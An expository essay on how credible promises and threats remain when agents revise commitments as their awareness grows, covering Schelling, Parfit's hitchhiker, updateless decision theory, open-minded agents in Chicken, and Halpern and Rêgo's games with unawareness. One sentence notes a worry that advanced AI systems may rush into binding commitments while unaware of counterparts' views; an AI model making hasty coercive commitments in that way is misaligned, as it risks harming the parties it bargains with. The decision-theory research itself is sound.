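# Credibility of commitments by agents that revise them as their awareness grows

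## Commitment, credibility and unawareness

In the study of bargaining and conflict, a commitment is an undertaking to act in a particular way later, which an agent gives to change what someone else does now. For example, a union tells an employer that it will strike unless wages rise, or a borrower tells a bank that she will repay. The counterpart, the party the agent hopes to influence, usually has to act before it can see whether the agent keeps its word. Its decision therefore depends largely on the commitment's credibility, which is the degree to which others expect the agent to carry it out.

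Real agents often cannot list everything that might happen, although most theories of commitment assume that both sides can. They commit themselves and later think of possibilities that had never occurred to them, and some will then want to reconsider. Their willingness to reconsider protects them from bad commitments, but it may also make their good commitments less credible.

### How a commitment works

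The economist Thomas Schelling set out the basic account of credible commitment in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows this and would accept much less. If the buyer declares that he will go no higher than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him, since he would pay $17,000 rather than lose the house. But suppose the buyer makes an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, he can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

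The buyer has gained by making some of his own options worse. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, makes the general point that whoever commits, threatens or promises visibly and irreversibly reduces some of his own payoffs, and so changes how the other side expects him to behave. The penalty works only by changing that expectation, so if the seller never hears of the bet, the buyer risks $5,000 without improving his bargaining position. A bet that the buyer can escape is not much better. Schelling noticed that the seller could offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer, and that the third person would have reason to accept, since he collects nothing if the house goes for $16,000.

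A threat is a commitment to do something the counterpart dislikes if the counterpart behaves in a certain way. Some threats need no binding because the threatener would carry them out anyway, as may be true of a firm that says it will match a rival's price cut. Threats are harder to make credible when carrying them out would also hurt the threatener, as with a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Once such a threat has failed, the threatener gains nothing by carrying it out, and both sides know this.

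A promise is a commitment to do something the other party wants, and people need one whenever an agreement leaves someone a reason to cheat. Schelling gave the example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly swear never to inform on him. Both want the oath to be binding, but they may find no way to make it so.

Deterrence uses a threat to keep a counterpart from starting something. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* points out that the threat also implies a promise, called an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only a person who believes that he won't be shot if he stops. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* makes the same point about pain in general, since a victim who expects to suffer whatever he does has no motive to comply. Deterrence can therefore fail because the counterpart doubts that the threat will be carried out, or because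 he doubts that he will be spared if he complies. An agent known for changing its mind may raise both doubts at once.

A sincere commitment can still lack credibility. Schelling observed that governments have made threats in earnest and then changed their minds when the time came to act. An adversary who expects them to "think it over once more" has little to fear. He advised leaving as little room for judgement as possible, because any loophole that the counterpart can see weakens the threat. He also described how to argue an opponent out of a commitment by persuading him that he has misjudged what it binds him to. In these cases the agent reconsiders matters that it could have considered at the outset, whereas an agent whose awareness grows may revise its commitment because of an idea it did not have then.

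### Uncertainty and unawareness

An agent is uncertain about a possibility when it has thought of it but doesn't know whether it is true, and unaware of it when it has never thought of it. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates the difference with a player who is missing a crucial rule of a board game. In chess, for example, a beginner might move a pawn two squares forward, so that it lands beside an enemy pawn. She is uncertain whether her opponent will take it with his knight or leave it alone. But she has never heard of the *en passant* rule, which lets the enemy pawn capture hers as though it had moved only one square, so she is unaware of that reply and has no opinion about how likely it is. If someone explains the rule to her during the game, she undergoes awareness growth, which means that she comes to conceive of a possibility she had not conceived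 of before.

Standard game theory cannot represent this beginner, because it assumes that every player knows every possible move. In *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, Halpern and Rêgo (2007) represented her by using several games instead of one. Each game describes the situation as some player might see it, and contains only the moves that player is aware of. Awareness can grow during play, sometimes because of what another player does. For example, an investor who uses an unusual strategy shows other investors that it exists.

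One might expect the ordinary rule for learning from evidence to cope with such discoveries. That rule is conditioning. On learning evidence E, an agent replaces its probability for each hypothesis H with

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Let X be the hypothesis that the opponent takes the pawn with his knight, and Y the hypothesis that he leaves it alone. In the beginner's view one of these must happen, so P(X or Y) = 1. Now she conceives of Z, the *en passant* capture, which excludes both. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 1, so the only probability left for Z is 0. No evidence E can raise it, because P(Z and E) is never larger than P(Z), so P(Z | E) = 0 / P(E) = 0. If she sees the pawn captured *en passant*, she cannot apply the formula at all, because her old beliefs gave that observation probability 0 and she would have to divide by it.

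The beginner had not assigned Z even a probability of 0, because she had not thought of it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes a patient in the same position, who learns something he had never considered and so cannot update on it in the usual way. The paper proposes first extending one's probabilities to cover the newly discovered possibilities, then conditioning as usual. It leaves open how much probability the new possibilities should get, apart from requiring Bayesian consistency.

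A cautious agent could try to prepare by reserving some probability, say a tenth, for whatever it has not thought of. Halpern and Rêgo allow for a player who suspects that an opponent has a move she cannot name. She includes a stand-in for that move in her picture of the game and guesses the payoffs that would follow. Her suspicion can usefully lead her to put off a decision in case more moves come to light, or to seek peace with an enemy who might have an unknown weapon. But reserving a tenth does not settle how much of it Z should receive once the agent becomes aware of Z, and a plan made for an unknown danger may not suit the one that appears.

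### Updateless agents

Some agents can make believable promises without a bet, a contract or a penalty. The standard example of one who cannot comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises her a large reward, payable at his house, if she takes him home. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he would not pay. The stranger can tell, and he spends the night in the desert. Parfit thought the man could not simply decide, there and then, to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

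Decision theorists now use the case, known as Parfit's hitchhiker, to test theories of rational choice. In the version in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the driver is very good at detecting lies and the traveller will die without the ride. A traveller who decides afresh on reaching town, by asking what she would gain from paying then, will not pay. She can foresee this in the desert, so she cannot honestly say that she will pay, and the driver leaves her there.

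A traveller who chooses by policy does better. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do after each observation one might make. As *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains, an agent that selects policies picks one before it updates on what it observes. In the desert, the traveller prefers the policy of paying after the rescue, because that policy gets her rescued. She then pays on arrival, even though she is already safe. Such an agent is updateless, meaning that it follows the policy that was best according to its prior, the probabilities it started with, even after evidence that would now favour another act. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* traces the idea to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009 and, before that, to the philosopher David Gauthier.

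Choosing a policy does not have the desired effect if the agent conditions on her observation first. A traveller standing in town might consider whole policies but still ask which is best for somebody already in town, and she would keep her money. For this reason, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) prefers the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

Philosophers disagree about whether the traveller who pays is being rational. Parfit agreed that the stranded man would be better off with a trustworthy disposition and that it can be rational to give oneself one, but he denied that this makes every resulting act rational. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. This disagreement hardly matters for credibility, since the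 driver only wants to know whether she will get her money. But she must be able to tell how the traveller makes decisions. The house buyer could show the seller a bet, whereas the updateless traveller has only her own character to show. If the driver cannot distinguish her from travellers who would not pay, the updateless traveller will also be left to die in the desert.

### When the prior left something out

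An updateless agent's prior covers only what the agent had conceived of when it formed the prior. Macé and colleagues note that this problem is worst for early commitments, because the agent has had less time to think. But agents often have a reason to hurry. Schelling argued that when both parties can bind themselves absolutely, the first firm offer wins. Macé and colleagues worry that advanced AI systems might rush into commitments for this reason while still unaware of, for example, an attitude to fairness that their counterparts hold.

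An updateless agent may settle on a policy and later conceive of something that would have changed its choice. If the agent is closed-minded, it keeps the original policy. This makes it consistent over time, and a counterpart who knows the policy can predict what it will do. But the agent may carry out a plan it would never have adopted had it been more aware, and occasionally it finds that its plan is impossible to follow and it has no other. For example, a chess player who has resolved to castle if her opponent gives check gets no guidance from that resolution once she learns that the rules forbid castling out of check.

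An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have held at the start, had it been aware of what it is aware of now. It then switches to the policy that is best by this reconstructed prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. Macé and colleagues define two versions of open-mindedness, but this basic idea is enough to distinguish such an agent from one that merely changes its mind.

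Suppose the hitchhiker is open-minded and realizes for the first time, on the road into town, that some drivers rescue everyone they meet and never think about payment. She asks how much weight she should have given to such drivers before anyone stopped, and whether paying would still have been the best policy. She disregards what she would gain by paying now, which is nothing, as she already knew in the desert. She also disregards how likely it seems, after an hour of conversation, that her own driver is one of these people. She pays if such drivers should have seemed rare, and keeps the money if they should have seemed so common that a promise was hardly necessary.

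How to construct this prior is disputed. An agent that spreads its probability evenly over the hypotheses it can think of would assign one half to each of two types of counterpart. Macé and colleagues offer this as an unrealistic illustration, and find it slightly more realistic to reason about the processes, such as evolution, that produce counterparts of each type. The two methods can give very different probabilities, so an agent may keep a commitment under one method but not under the other. Reverse Bayesianism, the best-known proposal, keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities fixed. Some philosophers reject it as a general rule, and it does not determine the probability of the new hypothesis. One can still analyse credibility by taking the reconstructed prior as given, as Macé and colleagues do, and working out what follows for an agent that has one.

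Open-mindedness seems sensible to the agent, but its counterpart sees a loophole of the kind Schelling warned about. Careful drafting cannot close this loophole, because neither side can list in advance the ideas that would lead the agent to revise its commitment. The seller of the house could at least calculate what the buyer would lose by breaking his word. If everyone knows that an agent will reopen its policy when it conceives of something new, how credible are its promises and threats?

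## How reopening a policy can undo a threat

Macé and colleagues study this question using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each must either swerve or drive straight on ("dare"). Each driver most wants to dare while the other swerves, but if both dare they crash, which is far worse for each than swerving.

In this version of Chicken, a driver called Alice faces a predictor, an agent that foresees perfectly how she will respond to anything it does. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making hers. Once the predictor has dared, she can only swerve or crash, but her policy can influence whether it dares, because it chooses its move by predicting her response. If her policy is to dare whatever happens, the predictor foresees that daring would end in a crash, so it swerves.

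Alice gets 0 if only she dares, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 in a crash. Her policy of always daring contains the kind of threat that Schelling found hard to make credible, because carrying it out would give her −10 when swerving would give her −1. A driver who decided only after seeing the predictor dare would always swerve, and the predictor would know this. Alice can make the threat believable because she is updateless.

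### The revision threshold

Alice's policy cannot deter a predictor that dares whatever she does. Macé and colleagues call such a predictor "crazy" and one that responds to her policy "normal". A crazy predictor need not be irrational. It might dare by mistake, wrongly expect Alice to swerve, or have evolved to like crashes. In realistic bargaining, a counterpart that has already committed to a principle of fairness Alice has never conceived of might play the same role.

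Suppose, to begin with, that Alice has thought of both types from the start and gives the crazy type probability p. When a predictor dares, she can't tell which type it is. If she always dares, a normal predictor swerves and a crazy one crashes into her, so her expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p.

Her alternative is to dare if the predictor swerves and to swerve if it dares. A normal predictor foresees that she will give way, so it dares, as a crazy one would anyway. She then swerves in every case, and her expected payoff is

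(1 − p) × (−1) + p × (−1) = −1.

Giving way is the better policy when −10p is less than −1, that is, when p is greater than 1/10. This threshold is the loss from giving way divided by the loss from a crash, so the more it would hurt Alice to carry out the threat, the less doubt it takes to make her drop it. If she would lose 100 in a crash instead of 10, she would give way as soon as she thought that more than one predictor in a hundred was crazy.

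Now suppose Alice starts out unaware of crazy predictors. She expects every predictor to swerve, so she adopts the policy of always daring and expects to get 0. If crazy predictors occur to her later and she is open-minded, she will reconstruct her prior to include them. The figure of 1/10 is then her revision threshold, the weight a newly conceived hypothesis must get in the reconstructed prior before the agent abandons its commitment. An even split between the two types would give the crazy type a weight of 1/2, well above the threshold.

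### Why a normal predictor dares

Macé and colleagues assume that Alice first conceives of crazy predictors when she sees a predictor dare. She had been certain that this would not happen, so she looks for an explanation. They acknowledge that she might think of a different one, such as that the predictor really swerved and her senses deceived her. In that case she would have no reason to give way. The example therefore depends on which explanation occurs to her, and the modeller has to stipulate this.

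Alice's situation includes both what she has seen and what she is aware of, so there are three possible situations. She may see the predictor swerve, see it dare while she still conceives only of normal predictors, or see it dare while she conceives of crazy ones as well. With d for dare and s for swerve, the policy ddd means daring in all three situations, and dds means daring in the first two and swerving in the last. At the outset Alice could not have specified the third letter, because she was unaware of the third situation. The predictor can specify it, since Macé and colleagues assume that the predictor is fully aware.

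A normal predictor can now foresee how an open-minded Alice will respond to each of its moves. If it swerves, nothing new occurs to her, so she dares and wins. If it dares, she conceives of crazy predictors and reconstructs her prior. If that prior gives the crazy type a probability above 1/10, she switches to dds and swerves. In that case the predictor does better by daring, so it dares and Alice gets −1. Against a closed-minded Alice, the same predictor would foresee a crash and swerve, and she would get 0. Both Alices make the same threat with equal sincerity, and neither has yet conceived of crazy predictors, but the predictor treats them differently because it foresees that only the open-minded one would revise her policy when she does.

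The predictor does not have to deceive Alice for this to work, because she can swerve without believing that it is crazy. Under her original policy a normal predictor would have swerved, so an agent that conditioned on seeing this one dare would conclude that it must be crazy. As an open-minded agent, Alice has to ignore that evidence and consider only how likely crazy predictors should have seemed before anyone moved. Her expected payoff of −1 from dds also accounts for normal predictors that dare because they know she will swerve. She may therefore strongly suspect that a normal predictor is taking advantage of her and still judge that swerving is the best policy overall.

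### Optimal or unexploitable

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable through awareness growth if, for some prior and some type of adversary, the adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new, and the policies the agent then considers best do strictly worse against that type than the ones it considered best before. Both sets of policies are judged from the agent's new point of view. Open-minded Alice meets both conditions when her reconstructed prior on crazy predictors exceeds 1/10. A normal predictor's best policy is to dare, which expands her awareness. Against a normal predictor, dds gives her −1, whereas ddd would have given her 0.

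Because of this possibility, they define two versions of open-mindedness. In the *ex-ante optimal* version (optimal as judged from the start), which is the one described so far, the agent always switches to the policy that its reconstructed prior favours. In the *unexploitable* version, the agent does the same unless the revision would make it exploitable, in which case it accepts only the policies that it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

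An agent cannot always be both optimal and unexploitable. Suppose Alice's reconstructed prior gives crazy predictors a probability of 0.3. Leaving randomised policies aside, her options are ddd, with an expected payoff of −3, and dds, with −1. The higher payoff makes dds optimal, but only ddd is unexploitable. If the probability were 0.05, ddd would have an expected payoff of −0.5 and would be both optimal and unexploitable. Macé and colleagues argue that, in general, the two aims conflict when three conditions hold. An adversary must be able to make the agent aware of something that changes its policy in the adversary's favour. The new policy must leave the agent worse off in the cases where the adversary causes the change, and yet be the best policy over all the cases that the agent now takes into account.

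The unexploitable version can lead to a crash that Alice sees coming. Whenever she meets a crazy predictor, she becomes aware of such predictors and then drives straight at it, following a policy she now considers bad. Macé and colleagues think this version gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation, and they prefer the ex-ante optimal one. They argue that if Alice endorses her new prior and rejects policies that are poor according to it, she has to accept that others will sometimes exploit her. This is a reasonable account of what Alice should do by her own standards, but it doesn't make her threat credible, because a normal predictor that knows she reasons this way will still dare.

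### What openness costs

How much Alice loses depends on how many predictors are actually crazy, which may differ from what she comes to believe. Suppose there are many drivers in Alice's position, each playing once against a predictor drawn at random from a population in which a share f is crazy. All the drivers start out unaware of the crazy type, and the open-minded ones would give it a probability above 1/10 once they thought of it.

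Closed-minded drivers get 0 against normal predictors and −10 against crazy ones, so they average −10f. The result for open-minded drivers depends on whether predictors can read their policy. If they can, every predictor dares, every driver swerves, and the average is −1. If normal predictors mistake open-minded drivers for closed-minded ones, those predictors swerve and the drivers get 0. Crazy predictors still dare, but the drivers think of the crazy type just in time and swerve, so they average −f.

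| Share of crazy predictors (f) | Closed-minded | Open-minded, and predictors know it | Open-minded, but taken for closed-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.1 | −1 | −0.01 |
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 | −0.05 |
| 10% | −1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 30% | −3 | −1 | −0.3 |

If any predictors are crazy, an open-minded driver whom predictors mistake for closed-minded does better than a driver who really is closed-minded, because she keeps the benefit of the threat and avoids the crashes. Openness therefore hurts her only when predictors recognize it, which lowers her average payoff from −f to −1.

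Real counterparts will probably read some agents correctly and misread others. If a share r of the normal predictors can tell that a driver is open-minded, her average is −f − r(1 − f). A closed-minded driver averages −10f, so being open-minded is better as long as r is below 9f/(1 − f). That limit is about 47% when 5% of predictors are crazy, but only about 9% when 1% are. An agent that seldom meets an undeterrable counterpart therefore has good reason to worry about being transparent.

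Whether an open-minded driver does worse than a closed-minded one also depends on how accurate her reconstructed prior is. If her new estimate of f is correct, she gives way only when f really is above 1/10, and then she does better than a closed-minded driver even if every predictor reads her. She does worse only when she has overestimated how common crazy predictors are and enough normal predictors read her. So an adversary can exploit Alice, in Macé and colleagues' sense, even though she has chosen the policy with the best average result.

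Repeated encounters could make the loss permanent. *Self-confirming Games* (2017) describes a player who can delegate a decision to someone else but is aware of only two of that person's three possible actions. After one round of rational play, she knows about the third action, which changes the game from then on. Similarly, once an open-minded Alice has seen one predictor dare, she starts the next round already aware that predictors may be crazy. If she still assigns crazy predictors a probability above 1/10, normal predictors will keep daring and she will lose 1 each time.

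A closed-minded Alice who meets only normal predictors never sees a predictor dare, so she never finds out that crazy ones exist. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) calls a game self-confirming when rational play no longer reveals anything that would change how the players view the game, and notes that players may still differ in what they are aware of. Alice's threat could work for years in such a game, even though she is wrong about which kinds of predictors she might face.

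### Objections to reopening a threat

One could object that a driver's ability to revoke her threat can only weaken it, since in ordinary Chicken the player who commits first wins. On this view, Alice should estimate how likely she is to meet each kind of counterpart, allowing for kinds she cannot name, and then decide whether to commit. She should not plan around later changes of mind, because a coherent agent cannot expect evidence to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. If she expected to find crazy predictors more likely tomorrow, she should already find them more likely today.

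The objection is correct about normal predictors, against whom Alice does exactly 1 worse if she can revoke her threat. But it doesn't follow that she loses on average, and when 30% of predictors are crazy, a driver who cannot revoke her threat loses three times as much as one who can. The point about expected beliefs applies only to hypotheses an agent has already conceived, and Alice had no probability for crazy predictors to raise or lower. If she had allowed for kinds of counterpart she couldn't yet name, she might have been slower to commit, which would often be wise. But once she thinks of crazy predictors, she must still judge her commitment either by the prior she had or by the one she now thinks she should have had.

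A more serious worry is that counterparts will expand Alice's awareness on purpose. Anyone who knows that she is open-minded has a reason to do something she has never imagined, such as committing to an outlandish strategy. She will then take such strategies into account, and may conclude that she should have planned to give in to them. Agents that expect this of one another would have a reason to commit as early as possible, so open-mindedness would not end commitment races.

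A defender of open-mindedness can reply that Alice is no worse off than if she had been fully aware all along. Had she known about crazy predictors from the beginning and given them the same weight, she would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would also have dared against her. An agent that conditions on what it sees is in a weaker position, because any predictor can make it swerve by daring, however rare crazy predictors ought to have seemed, while open-minded Alice swerves only if the weight she gives crazy predictors passes her threshold.

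This reply shows that awareness growth need not create a new weakness, but it doesn't make her threat more credible. It also compares Alice with a driver who is aware of everything relevant, whereas a counterpart can choose what to make her aware of. Suppose that a licensing test keeps nearly all reckless drivers off the road, and that Alice has thought of neither reckless drivers nor the test. A driver who wants her to swerve has a reason to mention reckless drivers but not the test. She might then give reckless drivers a weight of 1/2 and swerve, whereas she might have given them 1/100 and held firm if she had also known about the test. Her growth in awareness has moved her further from the policy she would choose if she were fully aware.

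The reply also depends on Alice separating two effects of seeing a predictor dare. It makes her think of crazy predictors, and it is evidence that this predictor is one of them. She is supposed to respond only to the first effect. If the shock makes her feel that such predictors should have seemed common all along, the predictor has influenced the weight she gives the hypothesis as well as her awareness of it. In principle, she can prevent this by deciding in advance how to assign priors to hypotheses she may later conceive of. It is hard to say how well a real agent could stick to such a method.

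### Programs that have to be rewritten

The problem also arises without predictors or updateless agents. Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, reached a similar conclusion from an old puzzle in game theory. They consider a game in which player A can either end play at once, taking 1 and leaving 3 for player B, or pass the move to B. If A passes and B makes the reply that is best for B, A does well. But B threatens to make another reply, which would hurt them both, so A ends the game.

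These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium because each is a best response to the other. B's threat does him no harm as long as A believes it. But if A did pass, B would have no reason to hurt himself by carrying it out, so A should not have believed the threat. Rêgo and Halpern compare it to a threat to blow up the world if you catch somebody cheating, which causes no trouble if nobody cheats but is hardly believable if somebody does.

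One way to defend such threats is to imagine that each player writes a computer program to play the game and then leaves. Nobody can alter a program once it is running, so B's program will carry out the threat even though B himself would not. Rêgo and Halpern argue that this defence fails when awareness can grow. A player who discovers new moves during the game realizes that the program doesn't cover them, and must write another. Once players can change their programs, threats that were credible only because the programs were fixed lose their credibility again.

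Halpern points out in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* that a player can't plan in advance for discovering moves he hasn't conceived of. Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player a separate "local strategy" for every game he might at some point believe he is playing. These local strategies need not be related, so a counterpart who knows what a player would do in the game as the player now sees it may know nothing about what he would do after a discovery.

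To find out which threats survive, Rêgo and Halpern extend a stricter standard called sequential equilibrium. It specifies a strategy for each player and also the player's beliefs, at each point where she has to move, about which of several indistinguishable positions she is in. Write μ(h) for the probability she gives to position h, Pr(z | h) for the probability that the strategies lead from there to outcome z, and u(z) for her payoff. Her expected payoff from that point on is

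Σₕ μ(h) × Σ_z Pr(z | h) u(z),

and no other strategy of hers may give a higher figure. This must hold even at points that the players never expect to reach, which rules out B's threat. Her beliefs must also fit the strategies. At points that the strategies never reach, they must be the limit of beliefs that would make sense if everyone occasionally made small mistakes.

A generalized sequential equilibrium treats a player as a different agent in each game she might take to be the real one. Each agent must play a best response in the game as she sees it, and may assign probability only to positions she can conceive of. Rêgo and Halpern prove that every game in their framework has at least one such equilibrium. They include how awareness changes in the description of the game, much as Macé and colleagues stipulate what occurs to Alice when a predictor dares.

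They illustrate the idea with a game in which a threat fails because one player is wrong about what the other knows. Player 1 can make a risky move, L, or a safer one, A. Both players know about L, but player 1 wrongly believes that player 2 has never thought of it. He expects her to play r, as someone unaware of L would, and L is his best move against r. Player 2 knows what he believes and foresees that he will play L, so she plays l. He gets −10 and she gets −1. If she could have shown him that she knew about L, he would have played A, and each would have got 1.

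Player 2 did not need to bind herself, because l was already her best reply. The prospect of l failed to deter player 1 only because he misjudged her awareness. Being misread hurts player 2, though it helps open-minded Alice. Rêgo and Halpern point out that player 2 would profit from the same mistake if she got 3 instead of −1 when the players chose L and l. An agent may therefore want to reveal what it is aware of in some situations and hide it in others.

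Sequential equilibrium rules out Alice's threat in cases where open-mindedness would preserve it. Once a predictor has dared, swerving gives her −1 and daring gives her −10, whatever she believes about its type. Sequential equilibrium therefore requires her to swerve even if her awareness has not grown, so she could maintain the threat only with a program she could not alter. An open-minded Alice alters her program, but chooses the new one as if from the start of the game. If crazy predictors should have seemed rare enough, the new program will contain the same threat. Rêgo and Halpern's conclusion thus holds for a player who rewrites her program by asking what is best for her now. A player who instead asks what would have been best at the start drops the threat only if her discovery would have changed her original choice.

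### When the old program still runs

A program can run without using every available move, so a player whose awareness has grown often does not have to write a new one, although Rêgo and Halpern say that the player must. Suppose somebody who had never heard of castling wrote a chess program. It would miss some good moves, but it could play legally to the end of the game as long as its opponent did not castle either. If the opponent did castle, a program that looked only at the current position could carry on, but one that checked each move against a list of known moves would be unable to continue.

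Alice has even less need to rewrite hers. She has discovered a new kind of predictor but no new moves, and her original program already covers this case, since it dares if the predictor dares. A closed-minded Alice would let the program run. A machine that she had started and could no longer reach would also keep running it, and the machine's threat would be as credible after her discovery as before. The open-minded Alice rewrites her program because she thinks it is bad, and a normal predictor can exploit her because it knows she is able and willing to rewrite it.

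Awareness growth does force a rewrite when the program requires something impossible or gives no instruction. Suppose a union has committed to strike if the employer refuses a wage rise and to keep working if the employer grants one. The employer then offers the workers shares in the company, a possibility the union had never considered. The offer is neither a refusal nor a wage rise, so the program doesn't specify what the union should do.

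Macé and colleagues suggest that a closed-minded agent whose plan has become impossible to follow could be open-minded in just those cases, or could follow the workable policy closest to the original. The union could use either remedy, but both would give the employer a reason to look for offers the program does not cover. The union could avoid this by adding a default instruction at the outset to strike unless wages rise by a stated amount. The program would then cover even the unforeseen offer of shares, and the employer could gain nothing by inventing such offers. But the union might end up striking even when its members would have preferred the employer's offer to the wage rise.

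## When a revisable threat or promise still works

The predictor in Chicken knows exactly how Alice will respond, so her threat either deters it or has no effect. Ordinary counterparts can only guess. An employer facing a threatened strike doesn't know whether the union will think of something that makes it back down, and a supplier doesn't know whether a customer will still be willing to pay when the bill arrives. But a commitment that the agent may well revise can still change what they do, because neither needs to be certain that it will be kept.

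### How much doubt a counterpart can tolerate

Let r be the counterpart's probability that the agent will have dropped its commitment by the time it falls due. If the commitment is a threat, the counterpart would gain g by defying it and lose L if the agent carried it out. Defiance then has an expected cost of (1 − r)L, and the threat deters when

(1 − r)L > g.

If the commitment is a promise, the counterpart has to spend c in reliance on it and receives B if the agent performs. It relies on the promise when

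(1 − r)B > c.

Suppose an employer would save 2 by refusing a wage rise but lose 10 in a strike. He gives way as long as r is below 0.8. If he thinks the union is three times as likely to back down as to strike, r is 0.75, and he still gives way because refusing would save him 2 but cost him 2.5 on average in strike losses. Now suppose a supplier must spend 6 on materials for an order, and the customer has promised to pay 10. She accepts the order only if r is below 0.4. If r is 0.75, she would spend 6 and get back only 2.5 on average.

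The union's threat tolerates more doubt than the customer's promise only because of the figures chosen here. The highest tolerable r is 1 − g/L for a threat and 1 − c/B for a promise, so if the materials cost only 2, the customer's promise would also work up to an r of 0.8. A customer known for changing his mind can therefore make his promise easier to rely on by paying part of the price in advance. If he pays 4, the supplier risks only 2 of her own money for the remaining 6, and she can accept any r below two thirds.

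Threatening greater harm may not compensate for a threatener's unreliability. A longer strike also costs the union more, which lowers its revision threshold, so raising L may also raise r.

The inequality for threats also assumes that the agent won't harm a counterpart that complies. Schelling pointed out that deterrence fails without this assurance. If s is the probability that the agent inflicts the harm even after compliance, then complying reduces the expected loss by only (1 − r − s)L, and in the employer's case r + s must stay below 0.8. If he thinks there is a 30% chance of a strike even after he grants the rise, the threat stops working once r reaches 0.5. An agent that reopens its policy might think of a reason to punish someone who complied, as well as a reason to spare someone who defied it.

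### Surprise and delay

Gauthier (1994) observes in *Assure and Threaten* that a threat succeeds if the threatener never has to carry it out, whereas a promise succeeds only if the promiser keeps it. New ideas therefore affect the two kinds of commitment at different moments.

A counterpart deciding whether to defy a threat needs to know how likely the agent is to drop it after being defied. That probability may be far higher than the chance that the agent drops the threat at other times, because an agent that expected its threat to work will be surprised when it fails. The agent may then think of a new explanation, as Alice did when a predictor dared.

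A promise seldom fails in this way. If a neighbour helps with my harvest because I promised to help with hers, things have gone as I hoped. Gauthier notes that being called on to keep such a promise gives the promiser no new reason to think it was a mistake. But I usually have to help some time after she does, and I may think of something new in between.

The length of the delay matters a great deal. Suppose that in each week before payment is due, there is a 5% chance that the supplier's customer will conceive of something that makes him drop his promise. After n weeks,

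r = 1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is about 0.37 after nine weeks and just over 0.40 after ten. The supplier can therefore give him nine weeks to pay but not ten. A constant weekly chance is a simplification, since ideas may come in bursts. For a more general treatment, Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, provides a framework for decisions over long periods in which people expect their awareness to grow.

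Threats can also lapse with time. The union might think of a reason not to strike months before the employer decides. But unless he finds out, the threat still deters him, and the union never has to reveal that it has changed its mind. By contrast, a customer who has privately decided not to pay as promised cannot hide this once the bill is due.

### New hypotheses and old temptations

An agent that is willing to revise a promise will not necessarily do so whenever keeping it becomes inconvenient, though its counterpart might suspect otherwise. Suppose that rescue is worth 1,000 to the hitchhiker and that she must pay 100 for it. She already knew in the desert that she would be 100 better off keeping the money once she was safe. Because this is not a discovery, it gives an open-minded traveller no reason to revise her promise.

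Conceiving of drivers who rescue everyone, paid or not, could still change her mind. Let q be the weight she gives such drivers in her reconstructed prior, and suppose that all other drivers rescue only travellers who will pay. If her policy is to pay, every driver rescues her, and she gets

1,000 − 100 = 900.

If her policy is to refuse, only the unconditional rescuers stop for her, and her expected payoff is

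q × 1,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1,000q.

Refusing is better only when q is above 0.9, so 0.9 is her revision threshold. If she split her probability evenly between the two kinds of driver, refusing would be worth 500 and she would still pay. In Chicken, where the threshold was 0.1, an even split was enough to make Alice abandon her threat.

The thresholds depend on the payoffs, so promises are not always so much sturdier than threats. If the driver charged 950, paying would be worth only 50, and the traveller would drop her promise as soon as q passed 0.05. If Alice lost 1.25 in a crash instead of 10, her expected payoff from always daring would be −1.25p, where p is the weight she gives crazy predictors. She would still lose 1 by giving way, so she would keep her threat until p passed 0.8.

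Many discoveries would not affect the hitchhiker's promise, because a new hypothesis matters only if it changes how paying compares with refusing. For example, on the road she might think for the first time of drivers who never stop for anybody. They would leave her in the desert under either policy, so they give her no reason to prefer refusing.

The driver's estimate of r therefore depends on how likely the traveller is to conceive of a relevant hypothesis and how likely she is then to give it enough weight. If the driver thinks there is a 30% chance that unconditional rescuers will occur to the traveller on the way, and a 10% chance that she would then put q above 0.9, r is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If the detour costs the driver 20, she can rely on a promise of 100 at any r below 0.8, so she has ample reason to stop. If the traveller will instead ask in town what she gains by paying now, r is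 1. Even a traveller who reasons properly might later be tempted to pretend she has made a discovery.

### Gauthier on promises and failed threats

Gauthier argued that a rational agent will keep most promises but will not carry out most failed threats. If he is right, counterparts should expect rational agents to drop threats much more readily than promises, even when no new hypothesis has occurred to those agents.

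Gauthier starts with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they harvested together, but the one whose crops ripen first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by helping her. If he always does what is best for him from then on, she can foresee that he will not help her, and both will harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on how well a person's life goes, including the effects of the promises it allows him to make sincerely and of the acts it recommends.

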